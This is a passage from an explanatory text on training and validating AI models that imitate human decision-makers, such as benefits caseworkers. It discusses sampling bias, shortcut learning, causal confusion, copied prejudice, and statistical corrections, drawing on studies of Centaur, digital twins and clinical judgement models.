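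This matters more because people don't decide alike everywhere. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a review, describes WEIRD populations as outliers on fairness, cooperation, conformity and moral reasoning, among other things. All of these could affect a decision about someone's benefits.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's training data are strongly biased towards WEIRD participants, despite including some cross-cultural studies. Their test on new participants can't measure the effect of this bias, because those participants came from the same experiments. Sixty thousand people are plenty for estimating how WEIRD participants choose, but adding more WEIRD participants wouldn't show how other people choose.

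### A large test of digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a digital twin's personal data can make up for the model's lack of information about the person's group. They used people from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences.

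The researchers invited these people to 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. A language model, usually GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions with each person's earlier answers in its prompt. The studies had 164 preregistered outcomes.

Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, if the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

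| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full data did not make the model's predictions significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did (p = 0.37), but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether the model puts people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given the full data, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person.

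The correlation of 0.197 looks far worse than the earlier results of Park and colleagues, whose interview-based twins seemed to do well. Part of the reason is that Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Correlations across questions can be high without any knowledge of the individual, because almost everyone answers some questions the same way.

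The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 human standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that a researcher could do about as well by asking ten people.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This suggests that the model has learned more about some groups than others, but the differences could have other causes. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a model that stays near the middle of a scale will be closer to moderate people even if it has learned equally well about everyone. Some groups may also answer less consistently, which would lower the noise ceiling for their twins.

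The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and some participants' answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 participants. So the personal data, though extensive, seem to contain only limited information about how someone will answer a new question.

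### Errors that come from the base model

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls in September 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found something similar with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were told which group to answer for, but their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The answers were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

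Researchers disagree about the direction of the errors. The Pew study found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups, whereas *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models make groups look more alike than they are, especially in attitudes that differ by religion or ethnic origin. In Ratto's results, the models exaggerated differences on some topics and reduced them on others, which suggests that both findings can be true. A single correction for all questions is therefore unlikely to work.

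A model can also produce false differences between demographic groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic fact at a time in the description of a respondent. The models' answers changed with every fact, including some that made no such difference among real people.

Some results from outside the United States are good. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared synthetic answers with a Chilean survey based on a random sample. Accuracy was above 90% on questions about trust, but it varied widely between questions and was highest for people aged 45 to 59.

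Most of these errors probably come from the base model, meaning the language model the builder starts from, or from the way the prompt describes people. A narrow training sample of caseworkers or survey respondents can't explain them, because the models were given only a prompt. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, which again suggests that the model is the source. Peng and colleagues suspect the same origin for their twins' excessive rationality, favourable view of technology and lack of variety, though they didn't test this directly.

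Adding simulated people won't correct an error in the base model, because they all share it. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to reproduce real polls with digital twins and found that more data and bigger models didn't help. One system, THESEUS, came within about two points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The three work with a company that sells surveys of real people, so they have a commercial interest in this result.

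If the imitator fails at a second office, the builder can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

1. Train a different base model on the same caseworkers. If the failure disappears, the first base model was probably responsible.
2. Train the original base model on caseworkers from several offices. If that removes the failure, the sample was too narrow.
3. Train a simple statistical model on the original decisions. If it fails on the same claims, the fault probably lies in the sample or the records.

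### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to recruit people who differ in ways that could affect their decisions. If the office wants to estimate the approval rate across all offices, adding offices helps far more than adding caseworkers:

| Who takes part | Standard error for all offices |
|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers from one office | 6.3 points |
| 400 caseworkers from one office | 6.0 points |
| 40 caseworkers from eight offices, five from each | 2.8 points |
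| 40 caseworkers from 40 offices, one from each | 2.1 points |

The last option has the smallest error, but with only one person per office, researchers can't tell whether an unusual result reflects the office or the person. Sampling five people from each office is a sensible compromise.

Capturing a rare habit requires a larger sample. If 5% of caseworkers handle a certain kind of claim differently, a random sample of six has only a 26% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance requires 59 people, and learning how those caseworkers handle the claim requires many more.

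*Weighting* is cheaper. Suppose 20% of the sampled caseworkers are new to the job, compared with 50% nationally. New caseworkers approve 60% of claims and the others approve 72.5%. Giving each new caseworker a weight of 2.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.625 lowers the estimated approval rate from 70% to about 66%. The builder can use the same weights in the training loss.

However, the estimate now depends heavily on eight people, and by a common approximation it is only about as precise as one from 26 equally weighted caseworkers, rather than 40. Weighting also assumes that new caseworkers in the sample decide like new caseworkers elsewhere. It can't correct for a local rule that everyone in the sample follows.

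A model can also include a term for each person:

log-odds of approval = f(claim) + u

Here f depends on the claim and u on the caseworker's leniency, so personal leniency affects u instead of distorting f. The model treats the values of u as draws from a bell curve, so a short record has only a limited effect on the estimate of a caseworker's leniency. If we apply this directly to approval rates for simplicity, with ρ = 0.059, a caseworker who approved nine of ten claims would have an estimated approval rate of 78%. For one who approved 90 of 100, the estimate would be 87%.

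To simulate a new caseworker, the builder draws a new u and keeps it for all of that caseworker's claims. This also reproduces consistent differences between people. But if all the data come from one office, the curve covers only the people that office employs. A single u per caseworker also won't capture habits that apply only to certain claims.

A related approach gives the model a separate output for each person. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, found that such a model predicted majority labels as well as or better than one trained on those labels, and also kept information about where people disagreed.

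The office can also use a *worst-group criterion*, which requires the imitator to match every group, not only the average, so that a good result for a large group can't hide a failure in a small one. But the worst result depends partly on chance. With ten groups of four caseworkers each, even a perfect imitator would typically be off by about 11 points in its worst group.

The groups therefore have to be few and large. With four groups of 50 caseworkers, a perfect imitator has an 80% chance of passing the ±5-point test in any one group but only a 41% chance of passing in all four. Raising the chance of passing in all four to 80% takes about 75 caseworkers per group, or 300 in total.

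If the office can't do this, it can limit its conclusion to the people it sampled: "The imitator matches caseworkers at this office on these types of claim." Anyone who wants to use the imitator elsewhere should test it there first. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise recommends collecting human results in the new setting whenever possible. For surveys, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides code and data for testing models on American and international questions, along with simple baselines fitted to human answers.

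Restricting the claim to the people sampled is always honest and takes no extra work, but it only helps if users respect the restriction. A vendor's customer may remember that the imitator "matches human caseworkers" and forget which caseworkers were sampled.

### When a narrow sample is right

A narrow sample is fine when the aim is to copy particular people. Pomerleau's ALVINN could learn to steer from a single driver because it didn't need to represent drivers in general. If the benefits office wants decisions like those of its three most experienced specialists, adding decisions by 100 ordinary caseworkers to the training data would make the match worse.

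The three specialists are then the whole population, so the office doesn't need to estimate how other specialists would decide. But it needs many decisions from each specialist, including some on new claims and some from a later month for testing. It should also report the results separately for each specialist, because an average of three people who disagree may match none of them.

This defence fails if the office chose the three as examples of good judgement and wants the imitator to show what good judgement is. Equally experienced specialists elsewhere might decide differently. The office can find out by having several of them decide the same claims. If they often disagree with the office's three, the imitator has learned how three particular people decide, and the office needs another reason to prefer those three people's decisions.

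## Testing whether the match rests on the right information

A good sample of caseworkers can show whose decisions the imitator matches, but not what information it uses to match them. Suppose the office sorted its 100 claims by type before the study, so decisions come in runs of about 14 approvals followed by 6 referrals. The imitator sees each caseworker's earlier decisions as well as the next claim. It can be right on 18 of every 20 claims without reading the files if it predicts that the caseworker will repeat the last decision. If it gives a repeat a probability of 0.9, its negative log-likelihood is 0.33, far better than the 0.61 of a constant guess.

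A *shortcut* of this kind is a pattern that predicts the recorded decisions but has little to do with why people made them. Testing on new caseworkers won't reveal it, because they decide the same sorted claims, and neither will testing on new claims if the office sorts those too. The imitator fails only when it works alone. If it always repeats its previous decision, every claim gets the same decision as the first one. If it draws decisions from its probabilities, it approves about half of all claims instead of 70%, because it is as likely to switch from approving to denying as from denying to approving.

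Earlier decisions contain some legitimate information, such as how strict a caseworker is, and the claim a caseworker has just finished may influence the next decision. Using earlier decisions becomes a problem when the imitator relies on them instead of the file.

### Causal confusion

*Causal confusion* occurs when an imitator bases its decisions on something that accompanies the human's decision but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well. But on a real road the light stays off until something else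 makes the car brake, so the second network drives better despite having less information. An approval letter left in the office's exported files would mislead an imitator similarly.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game. One network received the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure (lower is better) | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
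| Error on held-out driving data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary widely, so the difference between them is uncertain. But the network that better predicted the recordings clearly didn't drive better, and a builder who looked only at held-out data would have picked it.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common version of this problem, in which the imitator copies the previous action. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. Repeating the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one where the light changes, but a car that did this would never start moving. The problem arises when people's actions are strongly correlated over time and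 the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees.

They measured how well the last nine actions predicted the next one, for both the experts and the clones. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clones' actions were more predictable. The office can easily run a similar test by comparing how often real and simulated caseworkers repeat their previous decision.

Hiding the misleading input works if the builder knows which one it is. If not, de Haan and colleagues suggest a search:

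1. Train one imitator that also receives a list of the inputs it may use, and vary the list at random during training.
2. Find situations in which different lists lead to different actions.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations, or let the versions act and measure how well they do.
4. Keep the list that works best.

For the office, the inputs would be the fields of a claim and the earlier decisions. Ten inputs give 1,024 possible lists, but a single network covers them all.

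Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, note that nearly every known case of such a shortcut has needed its own fix, and that the general alternative, repeatedly asking an expert, is expensive. In the new case they add, a robot's main model stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it from the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. If the small network also sees the model's action, it can cancel that action out, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of examples. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction this way is equivalent to learning the whole behaviour, so more data won't remove the shortcut, but hiding the model's action from the small network does.

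### Taking away parts of Centaur's prompt

Since Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices, it could easily have learned to continue the patterns in them. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by withholding either the task information or the choice history. Centaur still beat the specialised formulas on some tasks when it saw no task information, and it did worse than the formulas on others when it saw no history. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

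The result shows that past choices are enough to beat a formula on those tasks, but not that Centaur ignores the task when it is included. Past choices can also reveal what a person has learned, since someone who keeps choosing the same slot machine has probably found that it pays.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play by itself. In one task, the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of another player, which was a learning formula. But in its own games Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, less than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched from the first option. Because the player being predicted was not a person, this is only indirect evidence about people.

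Their second task, the horizon task, did use human data. People explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur playing alone did not. This is hard to reconcile with the simulations by Binz and colleagues, in which Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. However, the two teams looked at different statistics, and Centaur could match people's average exploration across all games without exploring more when more choices remained.

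In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts for four tasks in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J for every response. They reasoned that, with the third change, Centaur would always answer J if it followed instructions.

| Prompt | Compared with the specialised formulas | Compared with Llama on the full prompt |
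|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Better on all four tasks | Better on two |
| Order to answer J | Better on all four tasks | Better on two |
| Past choices only | Significantly better on two tasks | Not a main comparison |

Centaur predicted people's decisions best with the original prompt on every task, so the information missing from the other prompts mattered. Liu and Ding still conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

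The test in which Centaur was told to answer J is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Below the order, the prompt still contained the real participant's session, in which the participant pressed other keys too. Centaur is meant to predict that participant's choices, and someone who has plainly been ignoring an order will probably keep ignoring it. A fairer test would leave out the earlier choices, or give the same order to people and record what they do.

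The choice of tasks also matters. Liu and Ding used the four tasks on which Centaur best matched people's decisions, apparently meaning those where its lead over the formulas was largest. On such tasks, Centaur can lose a lot of accuracy and still beat the formulas.

### What the 64% refers to

Live Science's article on the dispute, *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, mistakenly gives Centaur an accuracy of up to 64% across a series of experiments. The number comes from a single study, a social prediction game in which players guess the responses of either people or an artificial agent. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur guessed human responses correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones 35% of the time, a gap that the original human players also showed. The 64% does not measure how often Centaur matches people's decisions overall.

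Centaur's overall score of 0.44 on new participants corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made. Any match between this figure and a share of correct predictions is a coincidence, because the two measure different things.

Live Science also writes that Liu and Ding told Centaur to choose option A and that it kept choosing the correct answers. They actually told it to output J, and they measured the probability it gave to whatever people had chosen, right or wrong.

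### From matching behaviour to sharing a mechanism

Other critics object mainly to what people infer from the score. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody has tested Centaur severely on the effects psychologists use to tell theories apart. They also argue that it lacks basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly under simple changes or absurd instructions, and that even a perfect prediction wouldn't explain how people decide. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data that no human produced.

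The third complaint is not a problem for the benefits office, which wants an imitator to match caseworkers' decisions, not explain how they make them. But the second complaint could affect the match, because by claim 90 a caseworker has forgotten most of claim 3, while an imitator may still have the whole file in its context window.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output the "ascription fallacy". Aeroplanes and birds both fly, for example, but by different mechanisms. The paper's framework, LAPITHS, checks such inferences partly by comparing a system with what researchers believe people need for a task. The paper applies this comparison to Centaur on the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to a second choice that may give a reward. Researchers think people update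 their estimates after each reward and hold only three or four items in working memory. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task, and its memory has no comparable limit.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave other language models a description of the task's reward structure, without training them on human choices. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. If systems built so differently can fit about equally well, we can't identify the mechanism from a good fit.

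That argument holds in general, but this demonstration is rough. The researchers estimated the other models' probabilities by sampling answers but took Centaur's directly from the model, and they call the comparison descriptive. Some differences weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the results were equivalent. A good fit by other models also doesn't show what Centaur does internally.

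### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet replied to the shortcut argument with a larger set of removals. They used eight of their own models, trained by Centaur's method but with only 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments. They divided each prompt into instructions, stimuli (what the participant saw), feedback and past choices, and measured how much of the model's advantage over chance survived each removal:

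R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible answers, so ln k is the negative log-likelihood of an even guess. With two answers, ln k is 0.693. If the office's imitator scored 0.56 with all the information and 0.60 without the instructions, R would be 0.093 / 0.133, or 0.70. A score of 0.72 without them would make R negative, which means the imitator would do better by guessing evenly.

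| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced by generic words | −0.12 |
| Past choices with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

In the third row, phrases such as "some points" and "a shape" replace the details, and a bare list of permitted answers replaces the instructions. The layout stays the same, so the models still had every past choice in its usual place, but they no longer did better than chance.

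Oh and Gobet summarise this as a loss of 75.7% of learned information. More exactly, 75.7% of the total fall in R from the top row to the bottom occurred when they masked the stimuli and feedback. This isn't the share of what the models learned from training on human choices, because R is measured from chance rather than from the untrained base model's score.

Past choices may still contain useful information when R is negative. The models had trained on complete prompts, and a model can be confidently wrong on a prompt unlike those it trained on. Keeping the layout makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A builder would have to train a separate model on past choices alone to find out how much they can predict. A good score after a removal therefore shows that the imitator didn't need the missing information, but a bad score may mean either that it relied on that information or that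 the altered prompt was too unfamiliar.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, each trial is independent, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In a task where each offer depends on the previous answer, shuffling changed them considerably, as it should. The odd-one-out result is stronger evidence, because shuffling the second task creates sequences that could never occur and might change any model's predictions. But that result comes from one task, and a model that ignored earlier trials altogether would also pass.

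These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Oh and Gobet confirm Liu and Ding's finding that removing the instructions lowers performance only slightly. They also agree that past choices can be enough on the two sequential tasks where Xie and Zhu reported this, but find that past choices aren't enough on average across 27 tasks. Reliance on history seems to vary from task to task.

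The critics' test was also easier to pass than Oh and Gobet's. They checked whether Centaur still beat a specialised formula, whereas Oh and Gobet measured how much of its advantage over chance was left. On the three-option task that Binz and colleagues tested, where lower scores are better, Centaur scored 0.42, the formula 0.98 and an even guess 1.10. Centaur could worsen to 0.95, losing 78% of its advantage over chance, and still beat the formula.

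Nobody has yet run the full set of removals on Centaur, which is much larger than Oh and Gobet's models. Because removals measure prediction, they also can't settle the open question of why Centaur's behaviour differed from people's when Namazova and colleagues let it play alone. Oh and Gobet accept that models like theirs don't explain how a person arrives at a choice.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

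Two players can earn the same score in different ways. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and three AI agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's, and the median difference was small (Cohen's d of 0.08).

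People and agents behaved differently even when their scores were similar. Rmus and colleagues recorded features such as how often a player repeated a choice that had just been rewarded, switched after a loss, or explored early in the session. These features separated people from agents about as clearly on the 13 tasks with similar scores as on the other 17. An office that compared only approval rates could miss such differences.

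The researchers then trained language models to match the features directly, on three tasks that they could present as text. They added a second term to the usual loss:

L = L_actions + λ Σ wₖ [(fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

L_actions is the negative log-likelihood of people's individual actions. For each feature k, fₖ is the model's value over a whole simulated session, and μₖ and σₖ are the human average and standard deviation. The weight wₖ controls how much feature k counts, and λ controls how much the whole second term counts.

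In one task, players repeatedly choose among four decks of cards. Suppose the model took deck C last time and now gives decks A to D probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. On this turn, its tendency to repeat its last choice is 0.30, the probability of C. The program averages these values over the session. It also draws a choice on each turn so that the session can continue. Because features like this average come from probabilities, training can adjust them smoothly.

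For the office, one feature might be how often a caseworker repeats the previous decision. If real caseworkers repeat it 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 8 points, an imitator that repeats it 76% of the time adds (16/8)², or 4, to the sum before weighting. At 64%, it would add 0.25.

| Training | Distance from people on the training task | Distance on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 0.40 | 0.62 |
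| Single actions and session features | 0.22 | 0.66 |

(The distance is the average absolute value of Cohen's d over the features, so lower is better.)

Matching whole sessions nearly halved the distance on the task the model had trained on, but gave no benefit on other tasks. Centaur, with its much broader training, had a distance of 0.44 on the same three tasks. With the extra loss term, the model seems to learn the listed features and little that carries over to other tasks. The term also pulls every simulated session towards the human average, so it could make simulated people too alike. An office that uses it should keep some features out of the loss for testing and separately check how much the simulated caseworkers differ from one another.

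### Equal accuracy, different rules

Models that agree with a person equally often can follow different rules. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted several types of model to individual people's choices between kidney patients. In a study of 15 people, three model types averaged 90% accuracy on held-out choices, and several others averaged 89%.

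One of the three was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so a patient's fourth dependent counts as much as the first. Cousins and colleagues' own model learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results. It can therefore represent someone who considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many.

For one participant, their model learned something close to that rule. Having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression did not capture either pattern, yet its accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for the more detailed model. The standard deviations were 4 and 5 points, so accuracy alone was not enough to choose between the two.

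The true rule behind a real person's decisions is also unknown, so the researchers simulated a decision-maker. It gave a patient one point each for gaining more years of life, having any dependents and having waited more than six years, then added random noise. Their model recovered both thresholds and was 76% accurate. Logistic regression showed neither threshold clearly but was still 74% accurate.

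The office could easily end up in this position. Suppose one imitator lowers the odds of approval for every missing document, while another lowers them by the same amount however many are missing. If 95 of the 100 claims lack at most one document, the two can agree on all 95, and their accuracy can't differ by more than five points. They would disagree on a new benefit whose claims usually lack three documents. Without waiting for such a benefit, the office can write a few claims on which the imitators disagree and ask caseworkers to decide them. It would learn more from those decisions than from another hundred ordinary claims.

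### Four checks

The office can run these checks before its final test, with limits it has written down in advance:

1. Remove. Blank out the contents of the claims but keep the layout and the caseworker's earlier decisions. Knowing exactly how strict each caseworker is would improve a constant guess only from 0.61 to about 0.58. If the imitator still scores well below 0.58, it is probably exploiting runs or something else in the sequence.

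2. Replace. Change one fact at a time, including some that should matter, such as a missing payslip, and some that shouldn't, such as the reference number. Caseworkers should decide the changed claims too, so that the office can compare how far each change moves their approval rate and the imitator's. It can test a new instruction in the same way, without showing the imitator earlier decisions that contradict it.

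3. Reorder. Shuffle the earlier claims, keeping each with its decision, and see how much the imitator's probability for the next claim changes. Some caseworkers should also get the claims in a different order. If order affects their decisions, it should affect the imitator's by a similar amount.

4. Transfer. Let the imitator work alone through an unsorted batch of new claims, including some on which equally accurate models disagree, and compare its decisions with those of caseworkers who had the same batch. Scores on familiar claims are a poor guide to this result, as Oh and Gobet's models showed. If the imitator fails here, the office should go back to the first three checks on the new batch to find out which information it was missing or misusing.

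## What a matched system can be trusted to do

An imitator that passed all these tests would decide claims as the caseworkers do, even when the caseworkers are wrong. If they wrongly refer one valid claim in ten, a perfect imitator will too. If they are harder on claimants with foreign names, the imitator will be too.

### A copied prejudice

St George's Hospital Medical School in London built such a system long before language models. A member of staff wrote a program to grade applicants, repeatedly compared its scores with the selection panel's grades, and adjusted it until, by 1979, the two had a 90–95% correlation. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

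In *A blot on the profession*, an editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report that the program inferred race from surname and place of birth, because the application form didn't ask about it. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview for this reason. The program added no new bias, since it had learned to copy how the panel already graded applicants. The school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the UK Parliament.

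None of the checks on a match would have caught this. Changing only an applicant's surname would have moved the program's score and the panel's grade by similar amounts, so the program would have passed. Comparing St George's with other schools would also have been reassuring, because 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. To find an inherited error, the benefits office needs a standard from outside the reference data, such as the law, an independent review or what later happened to the claims.

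### Models that beat the experts they copied

A model fitted to a person's judgements is sometimes more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the same 11 personality-test scores. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the weighted sums with those diagnoses.

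The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

People get tired and distracted, so they rate the same patient differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same rating. On the other hand, a weighted sum loses any skill that it can't express, such as recognising a telling combination of scores. Goldberg's equation weighs these two effects against each other:

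gain = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the errors the two sums make, so it measures the skill that the formula does not capture.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
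| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Gained through consistency | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Lost with the other skill | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Net change in correlation | +0.03 | −0.02 |

A formula fitted to the average of 29 people's ratings did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. An office that can have many caseworkers decide each claim may therefore gain no accuracy from a model of their decisions.

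*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gave reason to doubt that the formulas had distilled the psychologists' expertise. Dawes and a colleague had chosen weights at random, making sure only that each score moved the prediction in the right direction. On Goldberg's task, the random formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. In predicting students' grades at Illinois, they averaged 0.51, compared with 0.50 for models of the judges and 0.33 for the judges themselves. Equal weights did better than models of the judges on all five tasks that Dawes lists.

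The experts' main contribution was knowing which facts to look at. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but the features did when a statistical model combined them. A system trained to match the ratings would have been useless for predicting survival, however closely it matched them. If the office wants correct decisions and knows which past ones turned out to be wrong, it should train on the outcomes instead.

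A model that copies a judge's decisions isn't always more accurate than the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies and counted the model ahead of the judge on 42 of 52 tasks, though on several of these the gain rounds to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts includes zero. In one study of estimating people's IQ from inkblot tests, models did clearly worse than the judges, though in another they did slightly better. Models also did somewhat worse than judges at reading polygraph charts and predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed.

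A model of a person's decisions can also lose its accuracy advantage over that person if it is badly built. Dawes knew of one published case in which the models did worse: 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies with 74% accuracy, while models of their decisions were 72% accurate. When Goldberg rescaled some heavily skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the loan officers they were based on.

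A model trained to match human decisions can remove only the errors that vary from day to day or from person to person. If every caseworker wrongly distrusts handwritten claims, the model will be biased against them too, and more consistently. To remove even the varying errors, the model has to give the decision it rates more probable each time, because sampling from its probabilities would reproduce the inconsistency.

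### Correcting a simulation with human decisions

Suppose the office wants to know what share of 10,000 new claims its caseworkers would approve. Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways to estimate this with an imitator. A researcher can treat simulated and human decisions as interchangeable because they matched well in an earlier comparison, or can collect some human decisions on the new claims and use them to correct the simulation.

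Simulated decisions are interchangeable with people's only if two conditions hold. First, the language model must not have trained on the kind of task used in the comparison, or its success there will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Second, replacing people's decisions with simulated ones must not change any average that the estimate depends on. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who could be confident of the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

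There is also little evidence that a close match between a model and people carries over to new cases. Of 53 studies that compared people with language models, only one tested the models' predictions on new scenarios. In the largest replication project, the share of main effects that language models reproduced dropped from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Hullman and colleagues do accept treating models as interchangeable with people for exploration, for example to choose which of many experiments to run with people.

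The correction method is called *prediction-powered inference*. For an approval rate, the estimate is

θ = H − λ(Sₙ − S_N)

H is the human approval rate on n claims that people and the imitator both decide. Sₙ is the simulated rate on the same claims, S_N is the simulated rate on the full set, and λ sets how much weight the simulation gets.

The imitator approves 72% of the 10,000 claims. The office picks 400 of them at random and has caseworkers decide those too. Suppose the imitator approves 73% of the 400 and the caseworkers approve 69%, so the imitator's rate is 4 points too high. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 69 − (73 − 72) = 68%, the same as subtracting the 4 points from 72%. With λ = 0, the office would ignore the imitator's decisions and report 69%.

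The best λ is the one that gives the smallest standard error, and it depends on how often the imitator agrees with the person who decided the claim. Without the imitator, the standard error is 2.3 points.

| Agreement with the person | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent number of human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 points | 0.05 | 2.3 points | 401 |
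| 80% | 2.2 points | 0.55 | 2.0 points | 545 |
| 90% | 1.6 points | 0.80 | 1.5 points | 915 |

At 60% agreement, using the full correction is worse than not using the imitator. At 80%, ten thousand simulated decisions are equivalent to about 145 extra human ones. Published gains have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined sample was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions.

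The correction doesn't assume that the imitator is accurate, but it does make other assumptions:

- The 400 claims are a random sample of the 10,000. If caseworkers choose the quick ones, the office learns how far the simulation is off on quick claims.
- The imitator has not trained on the human decisions about those 400 claims, and nobody has tuned it on them. Otherwise its error there will look too small.
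- The caseworkers who decide the 400 are representative of those whose decisions the office wants to estimate.
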